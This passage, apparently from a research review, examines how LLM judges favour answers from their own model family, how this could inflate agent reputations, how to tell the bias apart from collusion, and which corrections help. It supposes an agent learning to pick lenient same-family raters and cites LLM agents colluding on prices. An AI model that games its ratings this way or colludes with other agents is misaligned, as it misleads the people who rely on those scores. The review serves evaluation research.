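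*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in real judges. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models. Shared mistakes should therefore raise the ratings of weaker models in a judge's family more than those of stronger ones, whereas familiar text could raise the ratings of either.

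Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied similarity between models directly, whatever their family. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. At 50% accuracy, the figures are 25% and 25%. The researchers' measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

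similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing. On questions with ten options, two independent models with 50% accuracy would give the same answer 27.8% of the time (0.25 + 0.25/9). If they agree on 60% of questions, their similarity is 0.45. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree 81.1% of the time by chance, so if they agree on 85%, their similarity is only 0.21. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a confident choice counts for more than a near tie.

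Nine judges marked answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list of options and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers supplied the data on similarity, and the judges marked the free answers right or wrong without a reference. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models are right more often and also resemble good judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and significant for all nine judges.

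For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, where it was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model 41%.

Goel and colleagues note that they haven't shown similarity to be the cause, because they know of no way to make a model less similar to a judge without making it worse. Style might also contribute, since similar models may write alike and the judges saw the full free-form answers. Still, the link to shared mistakes is almost automatic here, because the judges had only their own knowledge to grade with. The finding is weaker evidence about tasks where answers aren't judged on correctness.

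Models from different developers also make similar mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, this similarity increased with accuracy. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that two models may agree because they reasoned independently, because both saw the test questions in training, or because they inherited the same habits.

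Models can share opinions about what makes a good answer as well as about facts. Wataoka and colleagues give the example of a user who asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer and GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4 may have preferred its answer because the opening sentence was familiar or because it valued the caution, and we can't tell which from its verdict alone.

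The same problem affects an experiment by Tan and colleagues, which Żatuchin also reanalysed. Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a source and one written by a model. They relied most on passages they had written themselves, and almost as much on those by a model of the same family, though with only two families the same-family result isn't statistically significant. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question restates the answer the model would give anyway. As Żatuchin observes, the data can't separate a preference for the model's own text from a preference for text that agrees with its answer.

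### Separating the causes

One way to separate opinion from wording is to have models choose among sentences that none of them wrote. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each make 30 selections of 20 items from the same 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7. The selections reflected each model's taste, and a simple program could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

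Without the wording, the judges showed no general self-preference. Among the eight judges whose scores varied enough to be useful, the average effect was 0.003 points, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Including the other two raised the average to 0.18, and individual judges varied widely. Describing a selection as the judge's own instead of another model's raised its score by about 0.4 points, regardless of its actual source. This suggests that shared taste isn't enough to produce self-preference, at least for stories, and that a belief about authorship can affect scores without any familiar text. The experiment didn't involve factual mistakes, where shared opinions are a more plausible cause of self-preference.

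A fuller experiment would use questions with checkable answers and vary three things independently: whether the candidate had learned from the judge's relatives, how predictable the judge found the answer, and whether the answer reached the judge's own conclusion. Unrelated judges would rate the same answers for comparison. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What the judge should favour |
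|---|---|
| Familiar text | Predictable answers, whoever wrote them and whatever they conclude |
| Shared opinions | Answers that reach its own conclusion, right or wrong, whoever wrote them |
| Other habits from shared training | Its relatives' answers, even when rival answers are equally predictable and reach the same conclusion |

Predictability is the hardest of these to control, because rewording an answer to make it more predictable may also make it clearer. *Who Judges Matters* calls for an experiment that varies predictability while quality stays fixed. Researchers could do this by training a copy of the judge to predict an unrelated model's ordinary text on other topics, without showing it any ratings, and then having both the copy and the original rate that model's answers. The answers and their quality would stay the same, but the answers would be more predictable to the copy.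 If the copy rated them higher than the original judge did, and its accuracy on the questions hadn't changed, predictability would be the likely cause.

Keeping quality fixed matters because familiar text may also be better. Garbled sentences have high perplexity, and so do many false statements if the model has learned the facts. For example, "The capital of France is Lyon" is improbable to such a model and also deserves a low score. *Who Judges Matters* controls for the overall strength of each family but not for the quality of each answer, so some of the apparent effect of likelihood may come from judges correctly scoring better answers higher.

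A better measure would be how much more predictable an answer is to the related judge than to the unrelated ones. Merits that any competent model can detect should make an answer more predictable to every judge, so their effect would mostly cancel out. *Who Judges Matters* recorded every judge's likelihood for every answer, so its data should allow this comparison. Even then, an answer might be more predictable to the related judge because both models have knowledge that the other families lack, in which case the answer would deserve the extra support.

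## How ratings inflate without collusion

Family preference, whatever its cause, can affect an agent's reputation once some of its raters belong to the same model family. If members of a family rate one another, they may all end up with better reputations than they deserve. This could look like a deal to an outsider, even though no agent has agreed to anything or learned that it benefits from doing favours.

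### What counts as collusion

In everyday use, collusion means an agreement, such as two sellers promising each other to keep prices high, or two agents exchanging messages and promising each other top ratings. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a study of pricing algorithms, the law also requires an agreement, so sellers that keep prices high without communicating generally act lawfully. Economists also include tacit collusion, in which each party learns that it benefits from cooperating and that the others will retaliate if it stops.

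*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn tacit collusion. In the paper's main simulation, two firms repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what every possible action will earn. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. They still settled on prices well above the competitive level, though usually below what a monopolist would charge.

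High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly may overcharge too. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked for "a reward-punishment scheme", in which a firm that undercuts its rival ends up worse off. They forced one program to cut its price for a single round and watched the other. The rival, for example, lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.54 in the next round. Both prices then drifted back up, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The punishment made the price cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

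The researchers also removed the conditions that collusion needs. Programs with no memory can't punish anyone, and these earned little more than competitive profits. Punishment does little to deter programs that give future profits a low weight, and their profits rose as little as 16% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, compared with more than 80% in the main simulation.

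Family preference doesn't require collusion. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* compared fixed pairs of answers and got no reward for their verdicts, so they had no incentive to trade favours and no way to do so, yet they still favoured their own families. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) makes a similar distinction for prices, treating collusion as one narrow case of anti-competitive pricing by algorithms.

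### From biased judges to inflated reputations

The argument that bias alone can inflate reputations has three premises:

1. Judges rate the work of models from their own family higher than unrelated judges do.
2. Agents in the pool rate other agents from their own family.
3. An agent's reputation is an average of its ratings.

If all three hold, agents with relatives among their raters get higher scores than they would from unrelated raters alone, starting with the first ratings.

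A simple model shows how large the effect could be. It is an illustration with chosen numbers, not a description of any real pool. Suppose raters give direct scores out of 100. Let q be the average score an agent gets from unrelated raters, p the share of its raters that belong to its family, and d the extra marks that a related rater gives. The agent's expected score is then

score = q + p × d.

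If every agent in a pool belongs to one family, with q = 80 and d = 5, every agent scores 85. This is level inflation, where all the scores are too high but the order is right. It does no harm to a user who only wants the best agent in the pool, but it misleads one who compares the 85 with scores from another pool or hires any agent above 83. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for limiting what agents can spend, warns that a buyer agent that turns a reputation score directly into a payment decision can put any amount of money at risk.

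With two families, self-preference can change the ranking. Suppose all the agents deserve a score of 80, and each rater adds 5 points for agents from its own family. If family A supplies 80% of the raters and family B supplies 20%, A's agents score 84 on average and B's score 81. This relative inflation creates a gap of (2p − 1) × d, where p is A's share of the raters and d is the number of points added. If each family supplies half of the raters, both score 82.5, which is too high but doesn't affect the ranking.

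Barring agents from rating themselves doesn't close the gap. In a pool of eight A agents and two B agents, seven of each A agent's nine raters are from its own family, compared with one of nine for each B agent. The gap is then 6/9 × 5, or about 3.3 points.

### The same pool with pairwise comparisons

Pairwise comparisons can't produce level inflation, since one agent's win is another's loss. They can produce relative inflation. Suppose an A agent and an equally good B agent compete. Let L be the same-family lift. If the two families are equally biased, A judges give it 0.5 + L/2 and B judges give it 0.5 − L/2. With a share p of A judges, its average support is

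p × (0.5 + L/2) + (1 − p) × (0.5 − L/2) = 0.5 + (p − 0.5) × L.

With p = 0.8 and the average lift from *Who Judges Matters*, L = 0.067, A's support is 0.520. More votes make this error more certain instead of averaging it out. A's agent would be ahead about 65% of the time after 100 independent votes, counting a tie as half, about 90% of the time after 1,000, and almost always after 10,000. Real votes aren't fully independent, so the certainty would build more slowly.

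The same bias could also hide a real difference, because an A agent that deserved 48% of the votes would get about 50% and appear equal to its opponent. On the Elo scale, getting 52% of the votes corresponds to a 14-point lead, which is larger than the recent nine-point gap at the top of the GDPval-AA leaderboard.

A lift of 0.067 is probably too low for this example. *Who Judges Matters* had four families, and judges gave average support of 0.551 to their own family and 0.483 to each of the others. The second figure is close to 0.5 partly because two-thirds of the contests behind it involved no relative of the judge. With only two families, every contest involves a relative of the judge. A's agent would then get 0.551 from the A judges and 0.449 from the B judges, which makes L about 0.10. Its overall support would be 0.531, and it would lead about 97% of the time after 1,000 votes.

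### When reputation decides whose ratings count

Some systems give more weight to raters with better reputations. *DRF* (2025), a reputation scheme for language-model agents, treats evaluations from agents with higher reputation as typically more valuable. If the reputations are already biased, this weighting could worsen the bias.

Suppose family A has 60% of the rating weight. With L = 0.067, its support is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.067 = 0.5067, and B's is 0.4933. If the system multiplies each family's weight by its support, A's new share is

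(0.6 × 0.5067) / (0.6 × 0.5067 + 0.4 × 0.4933) = 0.606.

After one round, A's share rises from 60% to 60.6%. If every round multiplies the weights again, it reaches 68% after ten rounds and 80% after twenty. An even split would stay even, but any chance lead would grow, so early luck could decide which family dominates the ratings.

But this runaway depends on the compounding, and the best-known system in which trusted raters count for more doesn't compound in this way. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposes a way to keep corrupted files from spreading through file-sharing networks. Each computer in the network turns its experience with the others into trust values and scales them to a fixed total. A computer's global trust is the sum of the trust values the others give it, each weighted by the giver's own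 global trust. This definition is circular, so the method repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing. The result is the principal eigenvector of the matrix of trust values, hence the name. Computers use the global trust values to choose where to download from.

In the example, suppose each agent divides its trust in proportion to the support it gives. A's agents, who are 60% of the pool, give 63.2% of their trust to A, and B's agents give A 56.7%. If t is A's share of the global trust, then

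t = 0.632 × t + 0.567 × (1 − t),

which gives t = 0.606. However often the calculation repeats, A's share stays there, because the individual opinions never change. Circular weighting is therefore not enough to make a small bias run away. The system also has to carry each round's gains into the next as new weight.

Two systems for training groups of models carry gains in reputation forward but also limit them. In *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), two models answer an instruction and the rest of the pool scores both answers from 1 to 10. Each judge's reputation sets the weight of its scores. The winner's reputation then rises and the loser's falls, but reputations that have recently been stable change less. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule with adjustments that also shrink over time. In a pool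 of eight models, reputations started equal, spread out, and settled by the fourth or fifth of eight rounds. Different models ranked highest in truthfulness and programming tests, which suggests that skill mattered more than any fixed favouritism towards one family.

These systems have another feedback loop, since all the models train on the winning answers. If one family's style wins slightly too often, the other models learn that style. Judges' preference for models trained on related data suggests that they might then favour those other models too. Jiang and colleagues found that answers within the pool became more alike on three of four measures, though diversity as rated by a language model increased. Their pool started with only one family, so the result can't show one family's style taking over another's.

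### What happened when the panel changed

*Who Judges Matters* provides the closest thing to direct evidence that the make-up of a pool matters. It compared different panels on the same pairs of answers, using a balanced panel with one judge from each of the four families as the reference.

| Panel compared with the balanced one | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| One judge shares a family with one candidate | 18.5% |
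| Qwen judge only | 22.1% |
| Gemma judge only | 58.3% |
| Balanced panel with one family removed | 2.2% to 13.4% |

Much of the 18.5% (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%) is probably ordinary disagreement between judges rather than family preference. Any two panels disagree on some contests, whatever families their judges come from. If a judge gives its own family about 5 points of extra support, that alone would change about one outcome in twenty, or one in ten if it only turned ties into wins. A fairer baseline would be a panel of the same size with no relatives of either candidate, but the study doesn't report one.

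The Gemma figure has even less to do with family, because Gemma's strong position bias keeps it from agreeing reliably with anyone. If the panel never declared a tie, coin flips would match it half of the time, so ties probably account for some of the 58.3% as well. A user who saw only that number might conclude that Gemma very strongly favors its own family, but its measured lift was 8.4 points.

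These results show that changing the raters can change who wins. The panels were fixed and no verdict affected a later one, so the results don't show whether reputations drift apart over time.

### How far the premises hold

The evidence for this favour is much stronger for head-to-head comparisons than for the direct scores that most agent registries collect. With d = 1 instead of 5, the family with 80% of the raters would lead by only 0.6 points out of 100. The lift can also be negative, as it was for the Llama models on medical answers, and raters would then lower the scores of models in their own family.

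Agents still rate others from their own model family mostly in laboratories. The ERC-8004 registries bar an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, as Xiong and colleagues describe, but they don't restrict which model a rater runs on. A thousand agents with different owners could all run on the same Qwen model and rate one another freely.

In research pools, related raters are already common:

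- Jiang and colleagues used ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained further on different material. Every judge was a relative of every candidate.
- One of the pools in Hahn and colleagues had nine models, at least five of them variants of Qwen2.5-7B. When one of these five competed with one of the other four models, at least four of the seven judges were its relatives.
- *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) tested a reputation scheme on five identically configured agents.
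- Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had 12 models write questions, answer them and score one another's answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each supplied two of the models.

None of these studies reports how scores from related judges differed from scores from unrelated ones. The claim that family preference inflates agents' reputations is therefore an inference from how judges behave in other experiments. Nobody has yet observed the effect in a working reputation system.

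Jiang and colleagues couldn't have measured the difference, since their pool had no unrelated judges. They found that reputation was only weakly related to performance, with an average correlation of 0.21. Family preference might explain some of this if judges most favour the models closest to them, as the studies of training data suggest they do. A model trained on material similar to the other models' could then outrank a better but more unusual one. Family preference doesn't explain the weak correlation if every model gets the same extra marks, because equal additions don't change the ranking.

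The data from Margalit and colleagues are more promising. They contain 55,440 scores that models gave one another's answers, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. Someone could compare the score Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Claude Opus 4.5 with the scores Opus 4.5 got from the ten unrelated judges, after adjusting for how strict each judge is. The researchers did adjust for strictness, and the ranking barely changed. But they used a single adjustment per judge for all candidates, which can't remove extra marks that a judge gives only to a model from its own family.

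Family preference could hardly have mattered in that pool. If one of a model's 11 judges is from its own family, an extra half point out of 10 from that judge raises the model's average score by less than 0.05. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models' scores for one another had a correlation of 0.90 with actual accuracy, while their scores for themselves had a correlation of only 0.54. This is good evidence that models from many developers can rate one another usefully, but it is weak evidence about pools where most raters belong to the same family as the model they rate.

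The easiest premise to confirm is that trust scores average ratings. *The Trust Fabric* (2025), a design for networks of agents, computes an agent's basic trust score as the average of the trust that other agents place in it. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) moves the old score part of the way towards each new result. Both methods smooth out occasional bad ratings, but not a constant bias. If related raters push the typical rating from 80 to 84, the score eventually reaches 84 too.

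Using the median instead of the mean would reduce the inflation when related raters are a minority but increase it when they are a majority. Suppose related raters all give 85 and unrelated raters all give 80. If 20% of the raters are related, the mean is 81 and the median is 80. If 80% are related, the mean is 84 and the median is 85.

Some newer designs don't use ratings at all. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores service providers by the payments that connect them to a buyer's existing trusted network. It was tested on 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total. Family preference could still affect the scores if buyer agents tend to choose providers from their own model family, since every such choice adds a payment to the data behind the scores.

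### Why defences against fraud miss it

Designers of reputation systems have mostly worried about cheating. *TrustFlow* (2026) lists false identities, reputation laundering and vote rings among the threats to agent marketplaces. Ramji and colleagues measure success by how much an attacker must spend, and report that their scores are about 23 times harder to manipulate than those from a standard method based on similar buyers. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues found that EigenTrust works well against three kinds of attack by malicious groups but poorly against a fourth, which uses two kinds of malicious member.

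Such defences would miss honest raters from the same model family, because these raters have real identities, do real work and give the scores they would give anyway. When Xiong and colleagues removed feedback from suspected fake reviewers in the ERC-8004 registries, 87% of the rated agents on the Base blockchain had no feedback left. Removing fake reviewers would not change the ratings from a pool of honest but biased raters, because none of them would be fake.

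### Telling bias from collusion

Collusion and self-preference can produce the same inflated scores, but the scores should change differently when someone interferes with the pool of raters. Nobody seems to have run these tests on agents that rate one another, so the table gives predictions.

| Change to the pool | If raters are only biased | If raters collude |
|---|---|---|
| Add a related model that never rates anyone | It gets the same favour as other relatives | It gets less, because it can't return the favour |
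| Make one agent mark a relative down | The relative's later ratings don't change | The relative marks it down for a while, then relents |
| Hide who gave each rating | No change | Favours weaken, because nobody can tell who kept their side |
| Stop ratings from affecting pay or work | No change | Favours fade as the raters learn that they no longer pay |
| Add raters but keep each family's share the same | No change | Favours become harder to keep up |

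The last row follows from the formulas above, in which the share of related raters matters but their number does not. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that price collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, both in theory and in laboratory experiments. Calvano and colleagues found the same with their programs, although substantial collusion persisted with three or four of them.

Timing is a less reliable way to tell bias from collusion than it used to be. Bias is present in the first rating, while the programs in the 2020 simulations typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) shows that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive pricing much faster. A language model may not need to learn it at all, because its training data include plenty of text about returning favours. *Evaluating LLM Agent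 Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) cites a simulation in which language-model sellers held prices 30% to 40% above the competitive level.

A lack of retaliation isn't conclusive either. *Learning to Charge More* points out that tests for punishment can miss some of the high prices that learning programs settle on. Agents might similarly learn from rewards to rate one another generously without learning to punish. Stopping the rewards may not reveal this, because a model that no longer learns would keep rating generously.

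The most useful test is probably to include a related model that never rates anyone. This test doesn't depend on observing a punishment, and researchers could run it with existing models by adding a sibling model's answers to the pool without letting the sibling rate. If the sibling still gets the full boost in ratings, reciprocity isn't needed to explain the favouritism. But a colluding rater might not know which models can rate, so the test works only if the raters can see who rates whom.

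### An agent that chooses its raters

Inflation without collusion is hardest to distinguish from collusion when an agent can influence who rates it. Suppose an agent chooses which jobs to accept, and the client rates it after each one. Clients that run on related models give it 85 on average, and the others give it 80. If training rewards the agent for a high average rating, it may learn to accept more jobs from related clients. Raising their share from 30% to 90% would lift its average from 81.5 to 84.5, with no improvement in its work.

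The agent seeks out lenient clients because they give it higher ratings, which makes this more than bias. But the clients haven't learned or agreed to anything, and they would rate the same work the same way if the agent had never sought them out. Collusion requires at least two parties to cooperate, and here only the agent has changed its behaviour. A company that looks for a lenient auditor is in much the same position.

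The agent might not even need to learn. A marketplace that matches agents with the clients most likely to be satisfied would also pair models from the same family, because those pairs produce the highest ratings. The double-auction study suggests that models may choose to cooperate with agents more similar to themselves, so models from the same family that meet often could also be the most likely to start colluding.

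The formula q + p × d suggests monitoring p and d separately. If p rises while d stays the same, related raters are becoming more common but no more generous, which points to selection by the agent or the marketplace. If d rises while the raters still run on the same model versions, related raters have become more generous. They may have learned that generosity brings them work or good ratings in return, which would be collusion.

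## What a diverse pool of raters corrects

Self-preference bias distorts models' scores through ratings from other models in the same family, so the people who run a rater pool can limit the distortion by changing how much those ratings count. They can give every family equal weight, exclude raters from judging models in their own family, or estimate the bias and subtract it.

### One pool, three corrections

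A made-up pool shows how these methods differ. Every agent in it deserves a score of 80, so any lead is an error. Family A supplies 80% of the raters and family B supplies the other 20%. A's raters add 6 points when they score agents from their own family, and B's raters add 2. Before these bonuses, A's raters score every agent 3 points lower than B's raters do.

| Method | A's agents | B's agents | A's lead |
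|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.4 | 78.0 | 4.4 |
| Balance the families | 81.5 | 79.5 | 2.0 |
| Bar relatives | 80.0 | 77.0 | 3.0 |
| Subtract each family's true favour | 77.6 | 77.6 | 0.0 |
| Subtract 4 points from every relative's rating | 79.2 | 77.2 | 2.0 |

A registry can balance the families without adding raters by averaging the ratings within each family and then averaging those results. This reduces precision somewhat, because family B counts as much as family A despite having fewer raters. With 80 raters from A and 20 from B, the 100 independent ratings weighted this way are about as precise as 64 equally weighted ones.

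Balance reduces level inflation without removing it. If k families have equal shares and every rater adds d points for relatives, each agent gains d/k. With d = 5 and four families, that is 1.25 points. Relative inflation disappears, because everyone gains the same amount. But if the families differ in how much they favour their own, A keeps a lead over B of

(d_A − d_B) / k,

which is (6 − 2) / 2 = 2 points in the invented pool.

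### What balance leaves over

A diverse panel only partly cancels self-preference when some model families favour their own outputs more than others do. *Who Judges Matters* found a same-family lift of 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. On a panel with one judge from each of the study's four families, a Gemma answer would end up a little over 1 point above an even split with an equally good Llama answer.

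The clinical rankings by Ansari and colleagues offer a more striking case. Their panel was balanced, with two judges from each of four families. The other judges ranked Claude Sonnet 5's answers slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Sol ranked its own far more generously than Sonnet did. Combining each model's own ranking with those of the seven other judges gives average places (1 is best) of

- GPT-5.6 Sol: (1.7 + 7 × 4.7) / 8 = 4.33
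- Claude Sonnet 5: (3.8 + 7 × 4.5) / 8 = 4.41

and Sol moves ahead. One vote in eight was enough to change the order.

A balanced panel can also put outsiders at a disadvantage. Suppose three families supply one judge each, and each judge adds 5 points to agents from its own family. Averaged across the panel, those agents gain 1.7 points, while an agent from a fourth family gains nothing. The judges on AA-Briefcase come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so if they favour their own families, a Meta or DeepSeek model would be at this disadvantage. A balanced panel needs a judge from every candidate's family to be fair to all of them, which is impractical on a leaderboard with dozens of developers.

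### Barring relatives

Barring raters from scoring their own family's agents removes self-preference, and with it both level and relative inflation. But it also gives each family a different panel. In the hypothetical pool, only B's lenient raters score A's agents and only A's strict raters score B's, so A leads by 3 points. A family with harsh raters would gain from this rule because they would score only its competitors.

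A registry can adjust for strictness only if raters from different families have rated some of the same agents. With two families that rate only each other's agents, this never happens. If A's raters give B's agents 77, the scores don't show whether A's raters are strict or B's agents are worse. A third family makes the comparison possible. If A's raters give C's agents 77 and B's raters give the same agents 80, A's raters are 3 points stricter than B's, provided that neither family favours C. Koyama and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model favoured each other, which suggests that this assumption isn't always safe.

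In pairwise comparisons, a judge's strictness matters less because each judge sees both answers. The rule still needs at least three model families, since neither A nor B could judge a contest between them. The panels also differ in skill. With the four judges in *Who Judges Matters*, Gemma and Yi would judge contests between Qwen and Llama. Those contests would produce many more ties than contests with the steadier Qwen judge on the panel, because Gemma has a strong position bias.

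Barring a model only from rating itself is simpler, but it may leave much of the problem in place. Ansari and colleagues report that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's own answer, but their figure for self-preference makes it possible to separate out the favour for siblings. Let s be the number of places by which a judge ranks its own answer above where unrelated judges put it, and t the same for its sibling's answer. Half of the family average comes from own answers and half from siblings' answers, so

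(s + t) / 2 = 1.27.

The self-preference figure of 1.22 compares each judge with the seven others, one of which is the sibling, so

s − t/7 = 1.22.

The solution is s ≈ 1.39 and t ≈ 1.16, so on average these judges ranked a sibling's answer almost as generously as their own. With all eight judges voting, an answer gains (1.39 + 1.16) / 8 = 0.32 places from its family. Barring only self-ratings reduces this to 1.16 / 7 = 0.17 places, or about half. The sibling effect is much larger than any found with the HealthBench rubrics, which fits the pattern of more favouritism when judges compare answers side by side. Some of the favouritism may be deserved, but the physicians' verdicts weren't yet available to check this.

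### Who counts as a relative

All three methods require knowing which raters are related to which agents, and fine-tuning and distillation make that hard. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, classifies each judge by whether it belongs to the family of the model the researchers trained and by whether it belongs to the family of the model that produced the training data. Qwen3.8-27B belongs to the first family but not the second, so a rule based on the base model would exclude it as a judge, while a rule based only on the source of the training data would allow it.

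Pombal and colleagues suggest that most models are probably related to some degree, through distillation or similar training data. They say that how to define and measure relatedness is an open question.

Excluding raters from a model's official family can increase the influence of raters with a hidden link to it. Suppose four families each supply a quarter of the raters, and a model sold under family B's name was trained on family A's outputs. Because of preference leakage, A's raters score the model 6 points too high, which raises its average score by 1.5 points. If the registry's rules bar B's raters from judging the model, A's raters make up a third of the remaining pool, and the increase grows to 2 points.

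### Subtracting the favour

Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose subtracting the self-preference and family preference that their regression estimates. In the earlier invented example, subtracting 0.02 from the GPT judge's score for its sibling and 0.03 from its score for itself brings both to 0.87, matching the score for Llama's equally good answer. No rater has to be removed from the pool, and scores from related models still contribute any real information they contain.

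The method depends on scores from an independent source, usually people. When these are scarce, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend using a small sample of human scores to correct a large set of model ratings, a technique called prediction-powered inference. For example, a judge might give answers from its own model family an average of 0.93. People score 100 of those answers, and their average is 0.03 lower than the judge's on the same 100, so the corrected average is 0.90. For answers from other families, the difference might be only 0.01. The researchers therefore advise estimating the correction separately for the judge's own family and for other families, and for each quality that the judge scores.

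Correcting every family by the same amount isn't enough. In the invented pool, subtracting 4 points from every rating given by a relative leaves A ahead by 2, as balancing does. A correction estimated on one kind of task could also make ratings on another kind worse. Most judges in the study showed more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries, and Llama 3 8B marked down its own answers mainly when rating faithfulness to the source text.

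Without any human scores, the obvious substitute is the average verdict of the judges themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, trained a small neural network to pull each judge towards that consensus. Ten models answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs. In the ordinary Elo method, each verdict changes a model's score by

K × (result − expected result),

where K is a fixed number and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The network instead chooses K for each comparison and replaces the win or loss with a fraction. Its inputs include how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer the judge itself wrote. If a judge tends to reward answers that resemble its own, the network can learn to discount those verdicts.

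On 100 new prompts with human labels, the spread between judges' scores fell by 63%, and their average correlation with human scores rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But a plain average of the ten judges' original scores correlated even better, at 0.89. The network is therefore most useful to someone who wants a single judge's scores after training, while someone who can run all ten judges may do better by averaging their scores.

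Agreement among judges is a poor substitute for accuracy. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the comparisons with the judge's own answer. The judges then agreed with one another even more, but their average correlation with human scores fell to 0.51, below its starting value. The researchers call this a "false consensus" and acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share.

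Their own proof makes the limitation plain. It models a judge's new bias as

α × its old bias + (1 − α) × the average bias of all judges.

Averaging this over the judges gives the same average bias as before, although the judges are now closer together. That average may not be neutral in this pool, since three of the ten judges were GLM models, from the company where most of the researchers worked. If every family favoured its own models equally, the consensus would contain 30% of that favour for a GLM candidate and only 10% for GPT-4o, the only OpenAI model in the pool.

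### Mixed panels in practice

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, introduced the mixed panel as an alternative to using GPT-4 alone. Their panel had three smaller models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The models judged each answer separately, and the panel then took a majority vote on whether it was right or wrong, or averaged the scores if the models had rated it on a scale.

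On three sets of factual questions with reference answers, the panel agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4 did, at a seventh to an eighth of the cost. The panel's kappa values were 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. GPT-4's prompt explains some of the gap, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel's advantage over its best member was very small, and on the third set Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel.

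The evidence on bias comes from harder questions that require several searches. For each candidate, the researchers compared the accuracy calculated from a judge's ratings with the accuracy human annotators found, then measured how much this error varied between candidates. A judge that inflated every candidate's accuracy equally would have a spread of zero, so the spread reflects only relative inflation. It was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the worst single judge. However, the measure covers every error that affects candidates unequally, and averaging three judges would shrink most such errors even if no judge favoured its own model family.

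Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference in a panel of five models from five families that decided by majority vote. The table compares each model's self ratio when it judged alone with the panel's ratio on that model's outputs. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

| Member | Code, alone | Code, committee | Formatting rules, alone | Formatting rules, committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
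| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On code, the committee significantly reduced the ratio for every member except Qwen. On formatting rules, none of the individual changes was significant. The researchers conclude that a committee reduces self-preference without eliminating it.

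The ratios may make the committee look less effective than it was. Suppose an ordinary judge wrongly passes 10% of failed tests and a self-favouring judge passes 40% of its own, a ratio of 4. If the judges err independently, a majority vote of five judges, one of them self-favouring, passes 2.3% of that judge's failures and 0.9% of everyone else's. The ratio is still 2.7, but the gap, which is what raises a candidate's score, has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 1.4. GPT-5's ratio of 4.18 probably also reflects how hard its mistakes are to spot. A committee without GPT-5 would show how much, because GPT-5's own vote couldn't contribute to the ratio.

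Pombal and colleagues ran a similar check on HealthBench's medical answers, where the reference was a committee vote that included GPT-oss-120B. When they removed each judge's family from the vote, GPT-oss-120B's self ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67, while the other judges' ratios barely changed. This suggests that GPT-oss-120B's bias toward OpenAI models had changed some of the committee's verdicts.

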